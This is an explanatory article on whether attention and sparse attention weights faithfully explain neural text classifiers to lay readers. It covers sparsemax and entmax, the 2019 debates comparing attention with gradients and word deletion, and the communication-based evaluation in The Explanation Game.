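# Sparse attention weights as explanations of model behaviour for non-expert readers

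## How attention weights become an explanation shown to a lay reader

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes for one part of its input, usually a word of a text or a region of an image. The network uses these weights to average its internal information about the parts, so a part with a weight of 0.5 counts for half of the average and a part with a weight of 0.01 counts for very little. Because each word has its own weight, software can show the weights as shading that is darker over words with larger weights. Developers often place this display, called an attention map, next to a model's output to explain it. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might shade the words "superb acting" in a review that it labelled positive.

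Attention maps are one kind of highlight explanation, an explanation that marks parts of the input as important to the output. Their appeal is that anyone who can read can look at one. A lay reader, meaning a person without training in machine learning, needs no mathematics to notice that a word is dark. But ordinary attention gives every word at least a little weight, and over a long review the result is a wash of greys. Sparse attention is attention in which many weights are exactly zero, so that only a few words remain to show. (Engineers also use the term for methods that skip parts of the computation to save time. In work on explanation the purpose is readability.)

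Researchers study whether the words marked in these displays reflect what the model used, and whether readers come away with a true belief about the model. People often take an answer to one question for an answer to the other, even though an accurate display can confuse readers and a false one can be easy to understand.

### From scores to an output

Attention took its familiar form in an English-to-French translation system described in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014). In earlier translation networks, an encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. These networks translated long sentences badly. The new system kept one vector for every source word, and its decoder mixed these vectors in new proportions for each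 word of the translation. It scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.82 for a similar network without attention.

Those proportions are the attention weights. The steps are the same whether the output is a French word or a label such as "positive":

1. The network turns the $n$ input words into $n$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, called hidden states. Each belongs to one position, though it usually carries information from other positions too.
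2. The network compares each hidden state with a query, a vector that represents the current stage of the task. In translation, the query is the decoder's state just before the next word. The comparison gives each position a score $z_j$, which can be any number, positive or negative.
3. A normalising function turns the scores into weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$. None is negative, and together they add up to 1.
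4. The network computes the weighted average of the hidden states, $c = \sum_j p_j h_j$, and later layers compute the output from $c$.

Sparse attention changes only the third step.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a whole architecture, the transformer, around this operation. Today's large language models descend from it. In a transformer each position supplies a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The score is the dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and the weights then average the values:

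$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The transformer runs many of these computations in parallel, in attention heads that each have their own weights. The original model's encoder had six layers of eight heads, so it produced 48 sets of weights for one sentence, and the decoder added more. Anyone who wants to show a reader a single map has to choose among the heads or combine them.

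### The first attention maps

Attention was designed to help translate long sentences, but researchers also began reading its weights as an explanation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and a brighter cell for a larger weight. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal because the two languages put many words in the same order. They left the diagonal where the order differed. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, the bright cells started at "Area" and moved back one word at a time. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the plots show which source positions counted as more important for each word of the translation.

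This reading is unusually easy to check in translation, because anyone who knows both languages can confirm that "zone" translates "Area". There is no such check for a film review, because no dictionary lists the word a classifier ought to rely on. Even in translation, agreement shows only that the weights match a bilingual person's expectations, not whether the network would have produced another word if those weights had been different.

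Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) took the next step, from words to pictures, in *Show, Attend and Tell*. They trained a network to write captions for photographs. It represented each photograph by 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid, and computed a new set of 196 weights for every word of the caption. To make a map, they enlarged the grid of weights sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photograph, so the soft glow around a frisbee or a bird comes partly from the blurring. They wrote that the maps added "an extra layer of interpretability" and recommended them above all for understanding mistakes. When the network wrongly captioned a photograph "A woman holding a clock in her hand", for example, the bright region gave a hint of why. They measured only the quality of the captions. To support the maps, they gave examples and remarked that the maps fitted human intuition.

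In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues listed interpretability as a "side benefit" of the transformer and reported that many heads appeared to follow the grammar of the sentence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) attributes the appeal of attention weights to their form, an explicit map from word to word that resembles the way people read and that the opaque internal states of earlier recurrent networks did not offer. It treats such maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must check by intervening in the model, for example by switching a head off. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an active research question.

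### Softmax, sparsemax and entmax

The usual normalising function is softmax:

$$\text{softmax}_j(z) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

An exponential is always greater than zero, so softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, however low its score. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can. Sparsemax takes the list of scores and finds the nearest list of valid weights, "valid" meaning that none is negative and that they sum to 1:

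$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p}{\text{argmin}}\ \|p - z\|^2, \qquad \text{sparsemax}_j(z) = \max(0,\ z_j - \tau)$$

The second formula gives a practical way to compute the weights. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces any negative result with zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, then showed that softmax and sparsemax are two members of one family, α-entmax. Every member strikes a balance between putting weight on high scores and spreading weight around:

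$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z) = \underset{p}{\text{argmax}}\ \Big[\, p^\top z + H_\alpha(p) \Big], \qquad H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^{\alpha}\right)$$

The term $H_\alpha$ is a measure of spread (a Tsallis entropy), and the number α sets how it counts. As α approaches 1 the result becomes softmax, and at α = 2 it is sparsemax. For any α above 1 the solution again has a threshold:

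$$\alpha\text{-entmax}_j(z) = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Peters and colleagues also found a fast exact method for α = 1.5, which made that value a common choice. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) applied the family to transformer attention. The family is still used, for instance for very long inputs in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025).

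For example, a classifier might give the words in the film review "Superb acting, slow start" the scores 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.5.

Softmax exponentiates the scores to get about 7.39, 4.48, 1.22 and 0.61, then divides each by their sum, 13.70, to get the weights. For sparsemax, if only "superb" had a nonzero weight, the threshold would be 1.0, but "acting" scores above that, so it must be included too. With both words, the threshold is (2.0 + 1.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25. "Slow" scores below this, so the search stops, and subtracting the threshold gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. 1.5-entmax halves the scores to get 1.0, 0.75, 0.1 and −0.25, subtracts a threshold of about 0.18, drops the negatives and squares the rest, giving weights of 0.67 (0.82²) and 0.33 (0.57²).

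| Word | Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| acting | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| slow | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| start | −0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

With softmax, a reader would see all four words shaded, with "superb" darkest and "slow" and "start" very faint. With 1.5-entmax, only "superb" and "acting" would be shaded, with "superb" twice as dark as "acting". Sparsemax would shade the same two words, but with "superb" three times as dark as "acting". A reader of the softmax map might notice that the model gave the review's complaint a little weight, whereas readers of the other two maps would see only the praise.

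The scores are identical in all three cases, so the number of words on display is partly a product of the function. Sparsemax would admit "slow" once its score passed 1.25, while 1.5-entmax would admit it from about 0.36. Scale matters too: if every score doubled, sparsemax would give "superb" a weight of 1 and drop "acting" altogether. A zero therefore means that a word scored well below the leaders by a standard that the designer picked. It does not mean that the word scored nothing, since "slow" had a positive score. (In practice, a network that trains with sparsemax learns different scores from one that trains with softmax, so real maps differ by more than this arithmetic suggests.)

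### Choosing words afterwards or during the computation

A simpler way to get a short list of words is to keep softmax and, after the model has run, show the reader only the $k$ words with the largest weights. With $k$ = 2, the review above again yields "superb acting", and the reader cannot tell this display from the sparse ones.

The calculation inside the model is different, though. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that each hidden state is a single number and that a positive average leads to the label "positive". Let the numbers be 1 for "superb", 0.5 for "acting", −9 for "slow" and 0 for "start", which are extreme values chosen for illustration. The softmax average is then 0.54 + 0.16 − 0.80, or about −0.1, and the model labels the review negative. The top-two display still shows "superb acting". It omits "slow", which made the average negative because its weight, though only 0.09,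 multiplied a large number. With sparsemax the average is 0.875 and the label is positive. The hidden state at "slow" contributed nothing to that average, so leaving the word out of the display is consistent with the calculation.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, borrow terms from older statistical work on variable selection to describe the contrast. Picking the top $k$ softmax weights is a filter, applied after the model has finished. Sparse attention is an embedded method, because it picks the words as part of producing the answer. They call this selective attention and argue that it naturally favours explanations true to the model, since the mechanism that explains the decision can also influence it. The number of words sparse attention picks also adapts to the input, whereas $k$ is the same for a review of ten words and a review of five hundred.

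Selection during the computation was possible before sparsemax. A "hard" version of Xu and colleagues' caption network picked one image region at random, using the weights as probabilities, and ignored the rest. But a random draw blocks the ordinary method of training a network, which relies on calculating how a small change in each weight would change the result. Sparsemax and entmax also leave words out, but they still allow ordinary training.

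Researchers hoped from the start that sparsity would help readers. Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was almost the same with sparsemax attention (82.20%) as with softmax (82.08%). They then printed four examples, with the words that had non-zero attention weights in bold. In one, the first sentence described a boy on a camel in a crowded place, the second said that a boy was riding an animal, and the bold words were "rides", "on" and "camel". They called this "a compact and more interpretable selection". The example is a good one, but four correctly classified examples are weak evidence, and the selection in one of them is less clear. In that example, the second sentence described a girl with a blue jacket, and the bold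 words were "a pink coat" and also "yellow", the colour of her toy golf club.

Peters and colleagues likewise promised better interpretability "at no cost in accuracy". In their experiments on inflecting words (such as turning "draw" into "drawn"), the effect on accuracy depended on the output layer. In the setting with the most training data, when the output layer used 1.5-entmax, accuracy was 94.44% with 1.5-entmax attention and 94.36% with softmax attention. When the output layer used softmax, switching the attention to sparsemax lowered accuracy from 93.15% to 90.98%.

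A sparse attention map leaves fewer words to read by construction, but treating it as an explanation also assumes that the missing words played no part in the model's decision. That assumption is much less certain, and later tests examine it. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) identifies its weak point: the weights apply to hidden states rather than words. A zero at "slow" removes the hidden state at that position, but the hidden state at "acting" may already contain some trace of "slow".

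Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, worried more generally that researchers tended to declare a kind of model interpretable because it was sparse, then compete to make it sparser. They argued that this is reasonable only after experiments with people have shown that the relevant kind of sparsity helps.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

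Researchers distinguish several qualities when assessing whether an explanation helps. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They warn against confusing the two, with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case.

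A less dramatic example comes from film reviews on the website IMDB, which sometimes include the writer's own rating, such as 8/10. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, searched for small edits that would reverse a classifier's prediction for a review, and found that the classifier relied heavily on these ratings. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, measured the effect for another classifier on 100 test reviews that all contained a rating. When they replaced each rating with ten minus its value, so that a 9 became a 1, the predicted label flipped in 34% of the reviews. Deleting the rating flipped it in 9%.

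Suppose a display for one of those 34 reviews shades only the word "great". Almost anyone would accept it, since "great" is the sort of word that makes a review positive. But the display leaves out the number, which could change the label by itself, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. In the other 66 reviews, the swap did not change the label, so the same shading might have been fair. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and can vary from one input to the next. They expect that no method will be perfectly faithful in every case.

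A reader's approval does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore examine the model itself, most commonly by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for such tests even when a model is supposedly interpretable by design, and they cite attention as a case where that claim had already been questioned.

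Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already described the basic test, forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. They noted that lay people can take such tests, so the tests are cheaper to run than trials with doctors or lawyers.

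A high score on this test does not show understanding if the explanation gives the answer away. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by explaining one set of examples and asking about another. They also measured how well people predicted the model before seeing any explanations, and they balanced the examples so that people could not score well just by guessing the correct label. Their 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were not fully lay readers, and attention maps were not among the five kinds of explanation tested. On film reviews, none of the five clearly helped. The largest average gain was 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The students' ratings of explanation quality did not predict which explanations were useful.

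An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that shades random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with shaded punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every map would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

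## The 2019 tests of whether attention shows what a classifier used

Jacovi and Goldberg could cite attention as a disputed case because three pairs of researchers had argued over it in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that attention weights mostly do not explain a model's predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a different method and reached a milder conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, responded to Jain and Wallace with four tests of their own. All three papers studied ordinary softmax attention, mostly in text classifiers.

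### Attention compared with gradients and word deletion

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains outputs faithfully, words with large weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. Their main network had a BiLSTM encoder, which reads a text word by word in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can carry information from every other word. For contrast, they trained networks with a simple encoder that processes each word alone, so the hidden state at "waste" contains information only about "waste".

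The tests used ten English datasets. Seven were for two-way classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, whether an online post is about hockey or baseball, or whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes. Two were for question answering, and one was for natural language inference, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The texts ranged from single sentences to discharge summaries of about 2,000 words.

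They measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, while the attention weights stay at their original values. Deletion is cruder: remove the word, run the model again and record how far the output moves. To compare either measure with attention, they ranked the words by both and computed Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words in the text:

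$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table shows average values for some of the datasets, with a range where the average differed between labels. SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
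|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Language inference | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient put about two in three pairs of words in the same order, compared with one in two for unrelated rankings. On the hockey and baseball posts, agreement was barely better than chance. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on language inference.

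The last column is probably the most informative. Changing only the encoder raised the correlation on IMDB from 0.37 to about 0.65, which means that more than four in five pairs of words were ranked in the same order. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was low because each hidden state mixes information from several words, while an attention map shows each weight over a single word. If so, much of the disagreement comes from how the map displays the weights, not from how attention averages the hidden states.

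### Very different weights with the same output

To test whether different weights would have changed the output, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and altered the weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and took the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word originally had a very large weight.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost alone. For a single alternative set of weights $\tilde p$, the search amounts to

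$$\underset{\tilde p}{\text{maximise}}\ \ \text{JSD}(\tilde p, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\tilde y, y) \le \varepsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are. It is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when they put weight on entirely different words. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output probabilities. Jain and Wallace limited this change to ε = 0.01 for classification, or roughly one percentage point. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum.

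Jain and Wallace's leading example is a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the original attention map emphasised "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the output, so highlighting "waste" was misleading.

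The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model judged that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because the decision depended on a few telling words in the summary.

The arithmetic explains why such weights are usually easy to find. In a two-way classifier of this kind, the output depends on the average hidden state only through a single number:

$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_j p_j\,(\theta \cdot h_j)$$

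The final layer uses the vector θ to turn the average into the output, so $\theta \cdot h_j$ is the push that position $j$ gives towards "positive" or "negative". Any weights that give the same average push give exactly the same output. An IMDB review of average length has 179 weights, which have to satisfy only two equations: they must sum to 1, and the average push must stay the same. If "dreadful" and "boring" each push by −2 and the rest of a review pushes by 0, weights of 0.8 on "dreadful" and 0.1 on "boring" give −1.8. Swapping those two weights gives the same result.

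*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes a more extreme case, in which an encoder makes all the hidden states very similar. Their weighted average is then nearly the same whatever the weights are, so the weights mean little.

### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which hidden states matter to the layers after attention. They left aside how those states relate to the original words. They set a weight to zero, scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to 1, and ran the final layer. If the model's top choice of label changed, they counted a decision flip.

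Serrano and Smith tested models that predicted one of five or ten labels, either topics for Yahoo Answers questions or star ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Their main design computes attention twice, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. They tested only the attention over sentences, and a text typically had ten or fewer sentences. The figures below are sums of the relevant cells in their results for the version with a recurrent encoder.

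| Dataset | Label changed after removing the top weight | Label changed after removing a random other weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The most attended sentence clearly mattered more than a random one, but in about nine texts out of ten the model gave the same label without it. Serrano and Smith suggested that texts often repeat the evidence. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough. A reader who assumed that the darkest sentence decided the label would usually be wrong, though the model may still have used it.

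Next they removed attention weights one after another until the label changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. Removing the largest weights first often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight, usually took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. This advantage came from removing several weights. When they removed only one, the top weight by gradient changed the label less often than the top weight by attention in 14 of their 24 models. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight picked a better single weight than attention alone in all 24. Attention was therefore a reasonable choice, though not the best available, for a display that marks just one or two places.

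When a model used a recurrent encoder and computed attention over all the words of a text at once, Serrano and Smith often had to remove most of the words before the label changed. In several of their plots the median share removed is at or near 100%, even though they had already left out texts whose label never changed. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixed only neighbouring words, labels changed much sooner. With no encoder at all, labels changed sooner still, and attention ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. If the encoder has spread the evidence over hundreds of hidden states, a few of those states can't be the whole basis of the decision.

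### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four diagnostics

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and deletion convincing, but they objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the attention layer and inserted new weights, which they searched for separately for each text. No trained model had computed those weights, and they did not have to follow any consistent pattern across texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair comparison would use a model that produced its own alternative weights across a whole dataset.

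They rebuilt the BiLSTM classifier and tested it on six of the original datasets. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds more of the positive cases and gives fewer false alarms.

They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training a version with uniform weights, in which every hidden state counts equally. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia (deciding whether a patient's anaemia is chronic or acute) and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It fell by less than 0.01 on SST (from 0.831 to 0.822) and on two news-like datasets, one of them the hockey and baseball posts. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they wrote, and dropped the two news-like datasets. The hockey and baseball task had also produced some of Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, so part of the original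 evidence came from a model that barely needed attention. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also found that uniform weights made little difference in text classification, and warned against extending conclusions from that task to others, such as translation.

The next diagnostic measured how much attention varies between training runs. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For discharge summaries without the diabetes code, they varied a good deal from seed to seed, which made Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those texts less impressive. This variation also means that two equally good models could give the same reader noticeably different maps for one summary, though each map might still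 be faithful to its own model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then transferred the attention weights to a simpler model, which processes each word alone and averages the results using weights it is given and cannot change. They reasoned that if attention picks out informative words, weights from the BiLSTM should help this model. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
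|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with either uniform weights or the weights it learned itself, although the margin on SST was tiny. So the BiLSTM's weights carry information about which words are useful for the task, and a model with no access to context can use it.

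The bottom row comes from the fourth diagnostic, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the fair rival they had asked for. This adversarial model learned to copy the ordinary model's outputs while moving its attention elsewhere, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(y_a, y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_a \,\|\, p_b)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversarial and the ordinary model. KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much the adversarial model is rewarded for that difference. When λ was zero, the adversarial model's attention stayed close to the ordinary model's, with an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10. Larger values of λ increased the divergence. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversarial models with an average divergence above 0.4 and F1 scores about as good as those of the ordinary models.

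Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this lent some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but judged that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated the effect. In an IMDB review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", that search had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the adversarial model still gave several words more than 0.1 each. The results also varied by task. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 came with a large drop in performance, to an F1 of 0.690. On IMDB, a divergence of 0.615 came with no drop, and F1 was 0.905. Although Wiegreffe and Pinter were criticising Jain and Wallace, their IMDB model is good evidence for Jain and Wallace's side, because it computes its own weights and performs as well as the ordinary model, yet its attention maps look very different.

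Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with the results in the bottom row of the table. In the simpler model, the adversarial weights did badly on every dataset except anaemia, where they differed less from the original weights. They took this as a sign that the adversarial models had lost some understanding of the data. Another possible explanation is that a BiLSTM can carry information about "brilliant" into the hidden state at "by" and then attend to "by". Those weights would work well in the BiLSTM but be useless in a model that receives only the word "by" at that position. The transfer test therefore shows whether weights mark informative words, which is slightly different from showing what their own model used.

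### What a weak correlation can and cannot show

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor deletion scores are a definitive measure of what a model used. Deletion scores show directly how the output changes when a word is removed, but they can miss repeated evidence. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model used both. Jain and Wallace also conceded that unimportant words add noise to τ, which counts a disagreement about "the" and "of" as heavily as one about "waste", and that any threshold for a strong enough correlation is subjective. They doubted that noise fully explained attention's weak correlation with the other two measures, because it should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion.

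In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement with other importance methods should count against attention, by comparing several of those methods with one another. They included LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs obtained after hiding random words, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For a small transformer on IMDB reviews, the τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients was only 0.11, while attention had a τ of 0.13 with LIME and 0.18 with Integrated Gradients. If established methods disagree this much, attention cannot be ruled out as an explanation because it disagrees with them. They also show a sentence for which the average τ across methods was 0.01, although nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically".

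Their results are less reassuring about attention in the kind of model disputed in 2019. With a BiLSTM on the same reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed with each other at a τ of 0.65, but attention agreed with them at only 0.20 and 0.22. That gap still needs an explanation, which could be the mixing of words or something else. Agreement between the other methods does not prove them right. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition in each case, but this would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

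### An explanation or the explanation

Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights holds only if a faithful explanation must be exclusive, meaning that the actual weights do not explain an output if other weights would have produced the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

Both sides are partly right about the review with "dreadful" and "boring". With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, "dreadful" contributed −1.6 of the total of −1.8, and this is true even though different weights could also have produced −1.8. The actual weights are therefore relevant, and a map that reports them is accurate. But the alternative weights rule out the stronger claim that the model called the review negative because it attended to "dreadful" and would have decided otherwise had it attended to "boring".

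Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that researchers define "explanation" differently. Some use the word for any plausible account of a decision, so several explanations can coexist. Others want to understand how the model as a whole gets from inputs to outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that this second group can sensibly require that there be only one explanation, and that the adversarial models should concern anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace accepted that several explanations might be plausible at once, but thought the model should then highlight all of them.

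*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still relies on the phrase to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation of which statutes a model predicts. The paper also checks whether the predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed. This is better support than the phrase, since almost any highlight could pass as "an" explanation. The distinction also doesn't help lay readers much unless someone tells them about it, because a shaded review doesn't show that other shadings would have fitted the same output.

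### What the three studies left unmeasured

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. This is partly because the tests covered only English text, mostly with a short list of labels to choose from, and mostly used recurrent networks with one set of attention weights, whereas a transformer has many. Serrano and Smith noted that counting changed labels would not work for translation or language modelling, because almost any alteration might change the output. Later researchers repeated the comparisons with sparse weights, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the question to language models by intervening in their attention.

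The larger gap is that the 2019 studies did not test how people interpret attention maps. They compared attention weights with gradients, outputs and other weights. Jain and Wallace warned against using heatmaps to tell "just-so stories" about a model, but did not test what people conclude from them. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that judging whether an explanation is plausible requires human evaluation, and left that to future work. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports that attention maps can mislead people about which features a model relies on, which suggests that the warning matters in practice.

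## The 2020 experiment that treated explanation as a message to a layperson

Treviso and Martins presented *The Explanation Game* at a workshop in November 2020. Their test focused on the reader, whom the 2019 studies had left out. They treated an explanation as a short message about a classifier's output and counted it as a success if a reader who saw only the message could name that output. The reader was a small computer program in most of their experiments and a person in the last one.

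This gave them one scale for comparing sparse attention with softmax attention, gradients, word deletion and a family of models called rationalizers. They also trained a new explainer to score as highly as possible on that scale, and its results show that an explanation can score highly without being good.

### Classifier, explainer and layperson

The classifier reads a text and gives it a label, such as "positive". The explainer receives the text, the label and, if needed, the classifier's hidden states, and picks out some of the words. The layperson receives only these words, as an unordered "bag of words", and guesses the classifier's label. Treviso and Martins took the idea from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver win or lose together.

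Their measure is the communication success rate (CSR), the share of texts for which the layperson names the classifier's label:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n))) \,\big]$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the texts, and $C$, $E$ and $L$ are the classifier, the explainer and the layperson. The bracket counts as 1 if the two labels match and as 0 if they do not. Five invented film reviews show how the count works:

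| Review | True label | Classifier's label | Layperson's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative |
| 3 | positive | negative | negative |
| 4 | positive | positive | negative |
| 5 | negative | negative | negative |

The layperson matches the classifier on every review except the fourth, so the CSR is 4/5, or 80%. The layperson matches the true labels on only three of the five reviews. The third review counts as a success because the task is to predict the classifier's output, even when it is wrong. Predicting the classifier and judging the film review require different answers only when the classifier is wrong, which is rare if the classifier is accurate.

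The simulated lay reader was a linear model, which learns a weight for each pair of word and label and adds up the weights of the words it receives. Treviso and Martins chose a simple reader because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. They trained a separate reader for each explainer, using that explainer's messages paired with the classifier's labels. Unlike a person, who already knows that "dreadful" is a bad sign, the model starts without any English and learns whatever regularities connect messages with labels, whether or not a person would recognise them.

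### A parallel with older methods of choosing variables

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before neural networks, when they had to decide which variables to keep in a linear model. Treviso and Martins borrowed a typology from that work with three classes: filters, embedded methods and wrappers. Picking the top softmax weights is a filter, and using sparse attention is an embedded method. Wrappers treat the model as a black box and query it repeatedly.

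| Class | In older statistical work | In explaining one output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Train the model on many subsets of variables and compare | Delete words and run the classifier again |
| Filter | Score each variable and keep the best | Keep the words with the largest gradients or softmax weights |
| Embedded | Add a penalty during training that sets many of the model's weights to zero | Use sparse attention or a rationalizer |

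In the older setting, variables are chosen once, and any that are discarded are permanently removed from the model. An explainer chooses again for each text, so it might include "slow" in the message for one review but not for another.

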